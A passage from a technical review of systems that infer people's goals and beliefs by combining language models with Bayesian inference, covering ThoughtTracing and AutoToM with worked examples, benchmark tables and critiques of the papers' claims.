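If Alice's favourite food were Ethiopian, which is not on LAIP's list, LAIP would assign the probability to whichever listed preferences best explained her meals, even if they explained them poorly. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe the same problem in robots that learn from people. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down so that it will carry cups closer to the table. The robot's hypotheses don't include distance from the table, so it interprets the push as evidence about something else. They point out that standard methods choose among the hypotheses without checking whether any of them is correct.

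Their solution is to infer both the goal and β, the reliability of the person's choices in the softmax rule. Suppose a person has three options and always chooses one that fits none of the listed goals. At β = 2.08, each of these actions has a probability of 0.1 under every listed goal. At β = 0, where all actions are equally likely, the probability is 0.33. After three such actions, the observed behaviour is 37 times as likely under β = 0 as under β = 2.08. If the estimate of β stays low for every goal, the list is probably missing something.

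The warning doesn't always appear, because, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, a robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis and treat the remaining mismatch as noise, especially when it has a rich set of hypotheses to choose from. LAIP's lists are rich in this sense, since a hypothesis like "Alice is budget-conscious" fits many lunches. One of the 20 hypotheses was that her favourite cuisine was something "completely unexpected and unknown", which received a posterior of 0.057. A catch-all like this reserves some probability for unlisted hypotheses, but its likelihood is close to meaningless because nobody can say how often someone who loves an unspecified cuisine would order Thai food.

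Proposing new goals as evidence arrives, as in Block Words, gives the system more chances to include the right one. If each guess has a 2% chance of being the right goal, 20 independent guesses will miss it 67% of the time, but 200 will miss it less than 2% of the time. ThoughtTracing, a later hybrid, uses a language model to revise its hypotheses as evidence arrives. Repeated guesses from a language model are far from independent, though, so asking the same model again doesn't guarantee a new hypothesis. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, a 2026 study of a game with keys and boxes, the language-model proposals always began with the hypothesis that colours should match, while 21 of 100 children tried a combination that broke this pattern. The models were following their instructions strictly, so a different prompt might have produced more variety.

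A system can also use dialogue to correct its list of possible goals. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) presents GOOD, a system that adds goals when its current ones don't represent what the user has said and removes those that become unlikely. A later version, in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), has a language model compare candidate goals in pairs against the conversation. A goal with seven wins and one loss gets an estimated win rate of (7 + 1) ÷ (7 + 1 + 2), or 0.8. These win rates only rank the listed goals against each other, so the highest-ranked goal can still be wrong.

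*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a cooking assistant that infers goals from dialogue and observed actions. A language model updates a list of dishes the person might be making. When uncertainty is high enough to justify an interruption, BALI asks the question expected to narrow the list most, such as whether the dish will be warm or chilled. In 967 simulated cooking sessions without questions, BALI's top guess was right 57.5% of the time, only slightly less than the 62.5% it reached when it was given all 30 possible recipes in advance. Asking roughly two questions per session raised accuracy without the recipe list to between 75% and 79%, depending on the language model.

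The recipes were for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits, which any language model would suggest for a kitchen, and the simulated cooks made no mistakes. A person with an unusual goal would be a harder test. An observer also can't always ask the person. Carol would spoil the surprise by asking, and someone with something to hide may not answer truthfully.

Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model's list of plausible goals can contain stereotypes. Several of LAIP's suggestions about Alice concerned her background, for example that her family was from Greece or that she had grown up eating Chinese food, though the prompt gave little basis for either. If the prompt had mentioned her surname or ethnicity, the language model might have rated the matching cuisine as her most likely favourite before she ate anything. If it assigns that preference ten times the prior probability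 of another, the evidence must favour the other by more than 10 to 1 to reverse the order. The stereotype can also distort the likelihoods, for instance by making an ambiguous lunch seem typical of it. Gelpí and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but they urge caution about regarding LAIP's conclusions as more "rational" where an inference could harm a marginalised group.

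## ThoughtTracing: following a character's thoughts through a story

LAIP writes its 20 hypotheses before the person acts and keeps the same list to the end. That works for lasting food preferences, but characters in a story learn things and change their minds. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThoughtTracing, a system that keeps four guesses about one character's thoughts, written in ordinary English, and revises them after each event. A language model proposes the thoughts, judges how well each explains what the character does, and rewrites them, without a planner or a fixed set of variables.

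### Sequential Monte Carlo with four guesses

The design follows sequential Monte Carlo, the method that open-ended SIPS uses to track candidate words. Suppose a program is tracking Tom's thoughts as he walks down the hall. He leaves the light off and feels his way along the wall. Then his flatmate calls his name, and he stands still without answering. The program starts with four equally weighted explanations and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each action. The likelihoods in this example are invented.

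| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Likelihood of leaving the light off | New weight | Likelihood of not answering | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks she is asleep and doesn't want to wake her | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| He thinks she is awake and wants to avoid her | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| He wants to keep the hall clean | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| His feet hurt | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

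Two of the four hypotheses are now almost certainly wrong, and further work on them would be wasted. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 4 when all four weights are equal and 1 when a single hypothesis has all the weight. Here it falls to 2.5 after the first action and 1.3 after the second.

When the effective sample size drops below a chosen threshold, the program resamples. It draws four hypotheses from the old collection and may draw the same one several times. On each draw, a hypothesis's chance of being selected equals its weight. The program might end up with three copies of "wants to avoid her" and one of "thinks she is asleep". Each of the four then has a weight of 0.25.

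Copies are useful only if they differ, so the program then rewrites them. In one copy, Tom might think his flatmate is still angry about last week's quarrel, in another that she will ask for the rent, and in a third that she will notice he has been drinking. In a hypothesis where Tom thought she was asleep, he might now think she is talking in her sleep. If a program draws and weights its hypotheses correctly, the collection approaches the exact posterior as the number of hypotheses grows.

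### From a story to a trace of thoughts

ThoughtTracing takes a text and the name of one character. It first sorts the sentences into the character's actions, which include speech, and states, which are everything else. The language model then records what the character perceived of each. In one of the paper's examples, a baker named Lila checks that her oven is hot. A power cut then cools the oven, and Lila notices. If she had not noticed, the model should record that, and she would presumably still believe the oven was hot.

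The language model uses the first event to write four thoughts Lila might have, such as "the oven needs to be checked" or "customers will want warm bread." After each later event, it rewrites every thought to reflect the story so far.

Each thought then receives a weight. The language model rates how likely the character's action would be if she had that thought, choosing from six options that run from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". An ordinary program converts the ratings to numbers and divides each number by the total. For example, ratings worth 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 become weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. Kim and colleagues found that using these verbal ratings gave better and more stable results than taking probabilities directly from the language model, as BIP-ALM does.

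The program resamples if the effective sample size is below 2, and has the language model paraphrase the thoughts if their wording is too similar. At the end of the story, the language model condenses the four weighted thoughts at each event into a short paragraph and inserts it into the text. In one such paragraph, from a trace of the household test, David expects to find a certain object in the stove, opens it, sees two other things and learns that he was wrong.

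Finally, the language model receives the annotated story and a question about it. ThoughtTracing writes the trace without the question, so its hypotheses, unlike those in BIP-ALM and LIMP, cannot come from the answer options.

### Where the weights depart from Bayes' rule

In exact sequential Monte Carlo, the weight of a rewritten thought would be:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(new thought | old thought, percept) × P(action | new thought) ÷ Q(new thought)

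Q is the probability that the language model proposes that thought. ThoughtTracing keeps only the third factor, the rating of the action. Kim and colleagues say they left out the full calculation for simplicity, because it needs probabilities that most commercial language models don't provide.

The same action can therefore count as evidence twice, because the language model reads it before proposing a thought and then rates how well the thought explains it. Suppose two thoughts are equally probable beforehand, and the action has a likelihood of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The correct posterior for the first thought is 0.8. If the language model already proposes that thought 80% of the time, weighting the proposals by the likelihoods raises the figure to 0.94.

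The published formula also drops the old weight, so earlier actions no longer count directly. In Tom's case, the silence alone would give "thinks she is asleep" and "his feet hurt" a weight of 0.09 each, although the dark hall had favoured the first by eight to one. The language model rereads the earlier events whenever it rewrites a thought, which may make up for some of this.

The thoughts also overlap, as LAIP's hypotheses about Alice do. Lila can believe both that the oven needs checking and that customers will want warm bread, so a weight of 0.45 is not the probability of anything in particular.

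Paraphrasing is a weak substitute for the rewriting in Tom's example. ThoughtTracing always takes the language model's most probable wording, so identical copies would develop identically without paraphrasing, but a paraphrase adds no new idea. Paraphrasing is also triggered very easily. ThoughtTracing divides the number of words two thoughts share by the number of distinct words across both, and paraphrases when the result exceeds 0.25. For example, "Lila believed the oven should have been working" and "Lila believed the oven needed to be checked again" score 0.31.

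### Results on stories, conversations and searches

Kim and colleagues tested four language models on four benchmarks. The first was a reworded version of ToMi with 600 questions. The second was a subset of BigToM. After 510 people re-answered a sample of 600 items, the researchers kept the 249 on which more than 90% agreed, because many of the others had incoherent stories or debatable answers.

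They also used 64 conversations from FANToM and 200 text-only questions from MMToM-QA. A FANToM conversation counts as correct only if every answer about it is right. The simulated flats in MMToM-QA contain oddities such as a remote control in a fridge, so they replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters. The MMToM-QA scores are therefore not comparable with BIP-ALM's, or with those in *MindZero* (2026), which used ThoughtTracing as a baseline on all 600 original questions.

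The table compares ThoughtTracing with a plain prompt and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. The last column shows the two methods combined. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and backbone | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | ThoughtTracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi: GPT-4o | 59.5 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| ToMi: Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
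| ToMi: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8 | 58.3 | 74.3 | 61.5 |
| ToMi: Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.3 | 67.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| FANToM: GPT-4o | 11.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| FANToM: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| FANToM: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 17.0 | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| FANToM: Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 32.1 |
| MMToM-QA: GPT-4o | 56.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| MMToM-QA: Llama 3.3 70B | 47.0 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
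| MMToM-QA: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| MMToM-QA: Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.5 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 53.0 |

On ToMi, ThoughtTracing beat chain of thought with every underlying language model. On FANToM, combining the two methods worked best throughout, and for Qwen neither achieved much alone. People score 87.5 on FANToM's strict measure. Newer language models have narrowed the gap without a hybrid method. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* gives a score of 67.4 for GPT-5.5, though it used a different sample and a different grader.

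BigToM is missing from the table because the plain prompts already scored between 94.0% and 98.0% on it. Average agreement was only 79% and 68% on the two kinds of question that ask for the belief behind an action, so the filtering probably removed many of the questions that call for inverse planning. This may have made the benchmark easier.

Kim and colleagues write that ThoughtTracing improves every model on every benchmark, but Llama got worse on MMToM-QA and Gemini's BigToM score stayed at 98.0%. The baseline overall score of 56.0% for GPT-4o with chain of thought on MMToM-QA is also doubtful, because the paper lists 82.3% on belief questions and 56.1% on goal questions, which would average about 69%. If the two separate scores are right, adding ThoughtTracing to chain of thought did not improve GPT-4o's overall score on this benchmark.

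### Reasoning models on social questions

The study also tested the reasoning models of early 2025. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini have a setting for reasoning effort, and the table shows their results at the highest level.

| System | ToMi: false beliefs | ToMi: true beliefs | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with ThoughtTracing | 84.5 | 67.5 | 41.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o with both methods | 83.0 | 65.5 | 54.7 | 69.0 |
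| o1 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 37.9 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini | 99.5 | 28.5 | 1.9 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 37.9 | 49.0 |

In the ToMi columns, o3-mini with high reasoning effort scored 99.5% on false-belief questions but only 28.5% on the easier true-belief questions. A system that assumed every character was mistaken would show the same pattern. With low effort, o3-mini scored 62.5% and 65.5%, so its average was the same. The extra reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to attribute a false belief to a character, without making it better at telling when the character had one.

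Kim and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort did not reliably improve answers. Their scores support a milder conclusion, that more effort raised three scores and barely changed the others. o1 improved on ToMi (from 67.8% to 73.0%) and FANToM (from 28.3% to 37.9%), and o3-mini improved on MMToM-QA (from 55.0% to 71.5%).

All the reasoning models wrote much more for ToMi's belief questions than for its factual ones, and more for belief questions they got wrong than for those they got right. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.7 separate lines of thought before a wrong answer and 6.2 before a right one. The difference nearly vanished on MMToM-QA (6.8 and 6.5), and a confusing question could cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer, so these results don't show that long reasoning causes mistakes.

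With ThoughtTracing and chain of thought, GPT-4o matched o3-mini at medium effort on MMToM-QA, at 69.0%, with less than half as much output. This comparison doesn't count the text the language model has to reread each time it proposes or rates a thought, so the saving in computation is probably smaller than the saving in output.

The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and programming does not carry over to social reasoning. Later evidence is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) also found that reasoning models generally do no better than their ordinary counterparts, but *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning made answers more robust.

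### Better on beliefs, worse on goals

Most of ThoughtTracing's benefit comes from the perception notes. When Kim and colleagues removed them for three of the backbones, ToMi scores fell by 16.2 points for GPT-4o, 12.8 for Llama and 19.5 for Gemini, which is nearly everything ThoughtTracing had added. FANToM scores fell by 9 to 21 points. Giving all four thoughts equal weight, which removes the Bayesian part of the method, lowered scores by only 3.7 points on average across the three backbones and three benchmarks, and did not lower GPT-4o's score on FANToM. Letting the language model correct its earlier thoughts as it went along usually made the results slightly worse.

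These results fit what Pi and colleagues concluded from Ullman's stories, that language models often misjudge what a character perceives. They also suggest that a simpler program that only wrote perception notes might do nearly as well on false-belief tests, where what the character saw usually determines the answer.

Goals have to be inferred from the character's actions, and ThoughtTracing made models worse at this. On MMToM-QA, it raised the average score on belief questions from 61.5% to 68.6%, but lowered the average on goal questions from 36.0% to 29.1%, and goal scores fell for every backbone model. Adding chain of thought raised the goal scores to between 36% and 47%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

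Kim and colleagues examined the errors and found that the language models tended to propose that a person was looking for an object she kept coming across and leaving alone. GPT-4 made much the same mistake about containers that a person opens and closes again, and at least one later system makes it too. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system that correctly recorded that Karen had seen chips in a microwave and left them there, but its language model then inferred that she was looking for chips.

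The looser method extends hybrids to a wider range of situations. The same procedure handled short stories, group conversations and household searches without a PDDL description, special training or a list of possible goals, and it could handle Tom's walk down the hall just as easily. But there is no guarantee that more computation would bring it closer to the right answer. If the thoughts all share a misconception, using forty is no better than using four, and the factors missing from the weights would distort the result regardless of the number of thoughts.

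The weights also can't show a shared misconception. Four thoughts rated "very unlikely" each receive a weight of 0.25, as would four rated "very likely". The original ratings would show the difference, but ThoughtTracing passes only the rescaled weights to the summary.

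## AutoToM: choosing the variables automatically

Most hybrids fix their mental variables in advance, though it is hard to tell beforehand which ones a story like Tom's will need. BIP-ALM always uses a goal and a belief about an object's location, and LIMP always adds a belief about the other person's goal. ThoughtTracing generates whole thoughts without separating different kinds of mental state.

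*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds a new agent model for each question. It starts with as few variables as possible, computes an answer and measures how certain that answer is. If it is too uncertain, AutoToM adds a variable or looks further back in the story. GPT-4o does the work that requires language or common sense, and an ordinary program does the arithmetic.

### Building a small model

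GPT-4o first turns the question into a structured record. It names the character whose mental state is to be inferred, decides which kind of mental state distinguishes the answer options, and rewrites any assumption in the question as a fact. For example, "if Mark has been trying to get a salmon" becomes "Mark has been trying to get a salmon." It then copies out the character's actions and remarks, each of which marks one timestep, and the facts about the world at each timestep. AutoToM makes this record once and reuses it in every later calculation. For MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, the researchers first turned the videos into text with the methods of BIP-ALM and LIMP.

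Next, GPT-4o chooses from a menu of five variables:

- State: the actual condition of the world.
- Observation: what the character perceives of it.
- Belief: what the character takes the state to be.
- Action: what the character does or says.
- Goal: what the character is trying to achieve.

AutoToM prompts the LLM for only the variables needed to answer the question. The model always includes the state. If it includes a goal, it must also include an action, and if it includes an observation, it must also include a belief. AutoToM uses a separate prompt to check whether the question concerns one person's view of another person's mind. If so, the belief covers the other person's beliefs and goals as well as the physical world, as in the interactive POMDP that LIMP uses.

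These rules allow 30 models of a single timestep. The character either acts or speaks (two options). The model has no belief, a belief about the world, or a belief that also covers other minds, and either kind of belief may come with an observation (five options). The action or remark may be irrelevant, matter without depending on a goal, or depend on a goal (three options). The maze planner of 2009 and the food-truck POMDP both belong to this family. Because each timestep can have its own model, a story with three timesteps allows 27,000 combinations. AutoToM avoids searching them all by starting with only the last timestep and a minimal model of it from GPT-4o.

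AutoToM's variables can represent Tom's worry about what his flatmate will conclude, because a belief can be about other people's minds. AutoToM has no separate variable for habits, moods or the closeness of a relationship, so anything of that sort has to go into the wording of a goal or a belief.

### Noor and the oat milk

One of the paper's examples comes from BigToM. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. The task is to infer from Noor's behaviour which milk she thinks is in the pitcher. A barista who had noticed the swap would fetch more oat milk, while one who had not would use the pitcher as it was. When Gandhi and colleagues built BigToM, they found that the language models of the time did much worse on backward questions like this one than on forward questions, which start from what a character saw.

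AutoToM's first model of the story did not connect Noor's belief with her action, and it gave each answer a probability of 50%. Adding that connection changed the probabilities to 90% and 10%.

AutoToM needs hypotheses for every variable whose value the story does not reveal. The answer options supply them for the variable in the question, and GPT-4o writes the rest. The full model then multiplies the same three factors as the food-truck model, one each for what the character perceives, comes to believe and does. GPT-4o estimates each factor separately by choosing between "Likely" and "Unlikely", as in LIMP, so AutoToM also fails to penalise vague hypotheses.

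The program multiplies the factors for every combination of hypotheses and adds up the products that support each answer. Suppose Noor pours the milk from the pitcher into the drink. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they reproduce both of AutoToM's results.

| What Noor saw | Her belief | P(observation) | P(belief) | Product without her action | P(pours the milk) | Product with her action |
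|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The swap | Almond | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| The swap | Oat | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Nothing unusual | Almond | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Nothing unusual | Oat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |

Without her action, the two "oat" rows and the two "almond" rows each add up to 0.5. With her action, the "oat" rows add up to 0.45 and the "almond" rows to 0.05, or 90% and 10% after normalizing.

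The sum is exact for the hypotheses on the list, but the number of terms grows quickly. With five hypotheses each for goal, belief and observation, one timestep has 125 combinations. AutoToM limits the number by discarding any hypothesis with a very low probability in one of the factors. If Noor is in another room during the swap, it discards "saw the swap", which leaves two rows in the table before GPT-4o rates anything else.

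For questions about what one person thinks another thinks, AutoToM gives up some of this exactness. It samples a single state of the world from the first person's belief, treats that state as real, and then runs the usual inference for the second person. It repeats this step for each further level. This keeps a fourth-order question manageable, but it discards the first person's uncertainty. If Anne is 60% sure that the marble is in the box, AutoToM continues as if she were certain of one place or the other.

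### A stopping rule that rewards confidence

AutoToM scores each model with a utility:

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of latent variables)

The latent variables, which AutoToM has to infer, are observation, belief and goal. H is the entropy of the answer, a standard measure of uncertainty. It equals the sum of each option's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and ln 2, or about 0.693, when two options share it equally. AutoToM accepts an answer when the utility exceeds −0.693.

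Zhang and colleagues calculate the utility of AutoToM's models for another BigToM story. Kavya, a florist, sees some fresh roses. A monkey nibbles them when she is not looking, and she then arranges them in a bouquet. Does she believe the roses are fresh? The first model contains the state, her observation and her belief, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she does. Its entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for its two latent variables is 0.04, so its utility is −0.733, which is below the threshold. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. The probability rises to 0.97, the entropy falls to 0.135, and the utility rises to −0.195.

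When a model's utility is too low, AutoToM tests each missing variable and keeps the one that raises the utility most. It repeats this until no addition improves the utility meaningfully. Each latent variable lowers the utility by 0.02, so a new one helps only if it reduces the entropy by more than that. If the utility is still too low, AutoToM adds the preceding timestep with the same minimal model as before and starts adding variables again.

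On long stories, AutoToM can save a lot of work by starting from the last timestep. In the MMToM-QA question about Mark, he searches a flat over 23 timesteps and is finally about to open a microwave. A person who wants salmon and thinks there is none in the microwave would not open it, so the last action is enough to infer Mark's belief. From that timestep alone, AutoToM assigns a probability of 0.998 to Mark believing that the salmon is inside. The utility is −0.074, and AutoToM does not have to evaluate the other 22 timesteps.

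The paper's text and pseudocode differ on when the threshold applies. In the text, AutoToM checks the first model immediately and stops if its utility is high enough. In the pseudocode, it tries further variables first and checks the threshold only when deciding whether to go back a timestep. A programmer who followed the pseudocode would make extra calls on questions where the first model was already good enough, and might end up with a different model.

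The threshold is low on either reading. When a question has two options, a tie always fails, but a modest preference passes. A split of about 64 to 36 is enough with two latent variables, and about 67 to 33 with three. Questions with three options need a stronger preference. If the two less likely options are equally probable, the favourite must reach about 80% in a model with three latent variables.

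More importantly, the utility does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If the model of Kavya had given a probability of 0.97 to the belief that the roses were damaged, its utility would have been the same. The rule is based on the assumption that a model which leads to a confident answer is probably suitable. That is plausible for Noor and Kavya, where the uncertainty came from a missing variable. But a model can also lead to a confident answer because it leaves out evidence against that answer.

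Tom's story shows how this could happen, again with invented probabilities. He has seen a light under his flatmate's door and is walking past in his socks. Does he think she is awake or asleep?

| Variables in the model | Awake | Asleep | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.713 |
| Belief and observation of the light | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.651 |
| Belief and goal of keeping quiet | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.463 |
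| Belief, observation and goal | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.664 |

AutoToM would add the goal first, because that raises the utility most, and would then leave out the observation, because adding it lowers the utility. It would report an 85% probability that Tom thinks she is asleep. Using both clues, and treating them as independent, gives only 71%. The model with the higher utility therefore omits the light under the door, which is the best reason to doubt the answer.

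Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related failure, in which AutoToM fails to identify a relevant variable and ends up with an inadequate model. They also report that it sometimes proposes hypotheses unrelated to the question, and that GPT-4o's likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

### Results on five benchmarks

The researchers tested AutoToM on ToMi, BigToM, MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM. To save money, they limited Hi-ToM to 200 questions about the shortest stories. The comparison includes three reasoning models from early 2025 and SimToM, which prompts a language model to pick out what a character knows and then answer from that character's point of view. AutoToM, SimToM, LIMP and BIP-ALM all ran on GPT-4o. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last column is the unweighted average of the other five.

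| System | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.0 | 82.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 73.1 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 49.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
| SimToM | 79.9 | 77.5 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
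| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| LIMP | 44.6 | 61.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 48.9 |
| BIP-ALM | 55.6 | 50.3 | 56.2 | 33.9 | 14.5 | 42.1 |

AutoToM averaged 82.43%, 19 points above the 63.39% its backbone, GPT-4o, scored alone. It beat GPT-4o on every benchmark, though by only 4.5 points on BigToM. This is the most reliable result in the table because both systems relied on the same language model for all their common sense.

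According to the paper's abstract, AutoToM "outperforms existing ToM methods and even large reasoning models". This is true of the averages, where the best reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 74.18%, about eight points less than AutoToM. But AutoToM beat all three reasoning models only on MMToM-QA. DeepSeek-R1 did better on ToMi, Gemini on MuMA-ToM, and both Gemini and o3-mini on Hi-ToM, while o3-mini tied with AutoToM on BigToM.

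AutoToM led Gemini by 29 points on MMToM-QA, which accounts for most of the difference in their averages. Without MMToM-QA, AutoToM averages 82.3% and Gemini 79.2%, a lead of about three points. MMToM-QA is also the benchmark whose answer key came from an inverse planner, and its long searches through cupboards suit a method that tracks one person's goal and belief. The results support the claim that AutoToM was more consistent than any one reasoning model of its time, but they do not show that it was better at theory of mind in general.

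AutoToM's structure helped more on some types of question than on others. On BigToM's backward questions, which call for inverse planning, AutoToM averaged 75.8% and GPT-4o 62.8%. On forward questions about characters with true beliefs, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o (91.3% against 96.0%). BigToM contains twice as many forward questions as backward ones, so the overall score understates the gain on the harder backward questions. On ToMi, AutoToM raised accuracy on first-order beliefs from 80.3% to 95.0% and on second-order beliefs from 62.3% to 77.5%. But it got 7% of the questions about an object's actual location wrong, while GPT-4o made no mistakes on them, even though they require no theory of mind.

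On Hi-ToM, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65.0% on first-order questions to 25.0% on fourth-order ones, while AutoToM's fell from 75.0% to 55.0%. SimToM, which changes only the prompt, fell by the same amount as AutoToM, from 77.5% to 57.5%, so AutoToM's result is not strong support for explicit recursive models. At each of these two levels, SimToM and AutoToM differed by one question out of 40. Most of the benefit on this test seems to come from keeping track of what each character knows, whether or not a program then applies Bayes' rule.

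### Why BIP-ALM and LIMP did badly here

Both older hybrids had lower average scores than GPT-4o alone. Both assume a search for objects in a home, which most of BigToM and Hi-ToM does not involve. LIMP also handles only two levels of reasoning about other minds, while Hi-ToM goes up to four, and it answered only 6.5% of Hi-ToM questions correctly. It did better on MuMA-ToM, its designers' own benchmark, where it scored 76.6%.

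BIP-ALM's score on MMToM-QA fell from 76.7% in the original study to 56.2% here for a different reason. The rerun used GPT-4o without the special training that Jin and colleagues had given their language models. BIP-ALM's structure was right for the task, but the likelihood estimates were worse.

The low scores are therefore evidence of how narrow the two systems are, but they don't measure how well the systems work in the settings they were built for. Specialised programs can still do better than AutoToM on the tasks they were designed for. SymbolicToM, which builds a graph of who believes what and relies on ToMi's fixed sentence patterns, scored 98.6% on ToMi.

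AutoToM beat LIMP by about five points overall on MuMA-ToM because it did better on the social questions. It scored 77.0% on social goals and 79.0% on beliefs about the other person's goal, compared with 67.7% and 68.7% for LIMP in the original study. LIMP did better on beliefs about objects, scoring 93.4% to AutoToM's 88.3%.

### What the automatic choice of model adds

The researchers tested which parts of AutoToM matter by removing or replacing one at a time. The figures in the next table are from an earlier version of the paper, in which AutoToM scored 75.5% on MMToM-QA instead of 83.0%, so its average was 80.9%. Tokens are the words and parts of words that the language model reads and writes.

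| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Calls per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 80.9 | 30 | 11,300 |
| No pruning of hypotheses | 80.2 | 48 | 17,300 |
| First choice of variables never revised | 76.9 | 27 | 11,000 |
| Always a POMDP | 72.0 | 36 | 15,000 |
| Last timestep only | 68.7 | 17 | 7,200 |
| All timesteps | 78.0 | 50 | 21,600 |

Adding variables to GPT-4o's first choice raised average accuracy by four points. The gain was largest on BigToM (8.7 points) and Hi-ToM (6.0 points), and MMToM-QA showed none. Even without these additions, AutoToM was 13.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o alone, so most of its improvement came from GPT-4o's first choice of variables and the Bayesian calculation.

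A single fixed model would not have done as well overall. The version that always used a POMDP nearly matched the full system on BigToM and beat it on MMToM-QA, by 79.8% to 75.5%. But on MuMA-ToM it reached only 50.8%, compared with 81.4% for the full system, because an ordinary POMDP does not represent what one person thinks another wants. When the researchers specified a suitable model by hand for each benchmark, AutoToM averaged 82.7%, less than two points higher than when it chose the variables automatically.

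Using only the last timestep took little compute but left out too much information. On Hi-ToM, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 44.5%, since a character's belief depends on who was in the room several events earlier. Using every timestep took more compute and was slightly less accurate on average. On MMToM-QA, it gained only one percentage point over the full system while using 117 calls and 57,200 tokens per question, compared with the full system's 31 calls and 14,400 tokens.

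The published version needs about 27 calls and 10,000 tokens for an average question, while a plain prompt needs one call. This is manageable for a benchmark of a thousand questions, but a robot or assistant that had to make an inference after every action would have to wait for dozens of replies each time. Zhang and colleagues list the heavy computation among the system's limitations and suggest that future versions might choose the model and do the inference implicitly.

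The AutoToM paper describes the automatic choice of model as working "without domain knowledge", which is only partly right, because the prompts used to estimate likelihoods contain a good deal of advice. In one prompt, GPT-4o is told that a person who wants to help is likely to bring an object to where the other person wants it, and that a person who wants to hinder is likely to take it away. In another, it is told that a remark by someone who wants to hinder is likely if it differs from what the speaker believes. These rules supply much of the reasoning needed to answer the social questions in MuMA-ToM.

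A third prompt covers stories in which an object changes without the character's involvement, as in most of BigToM. It instructs GPT-4o to assume that the character did not notice the change unless the story clearly states that she did. This is sensible for a forward false-belief question, but it could cause AutoToM to err when the character's behaviour is the only sign that she noticed, for example if Noor threw the milk away and opened a new carton. The ablations left these instructions in place, so they do not show how much of AutoToM's accuracy depends on them.

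### Agreement with human judgements

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a poor test of whether AutoToM's probabilities are reasonable, and the stopping rule depends on those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore reran parts of the maze and food-truck studies, using written descriptions of six of the 2009 maze animations and seven food-truck animations, one of each basic type. The descriptions covered what was visible and how the agent moved, but not its mental states. They also changed the likelihood prompts to include the assumption that agents act more or less rationally.

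The table compares AutoToM's correlations with human judgements to those of the original hand-built models and of the simple movement-based rules that Baker and colleagues used as baselines.

| Judgement | AutoToM | Hand-built planner | Movement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the maze | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

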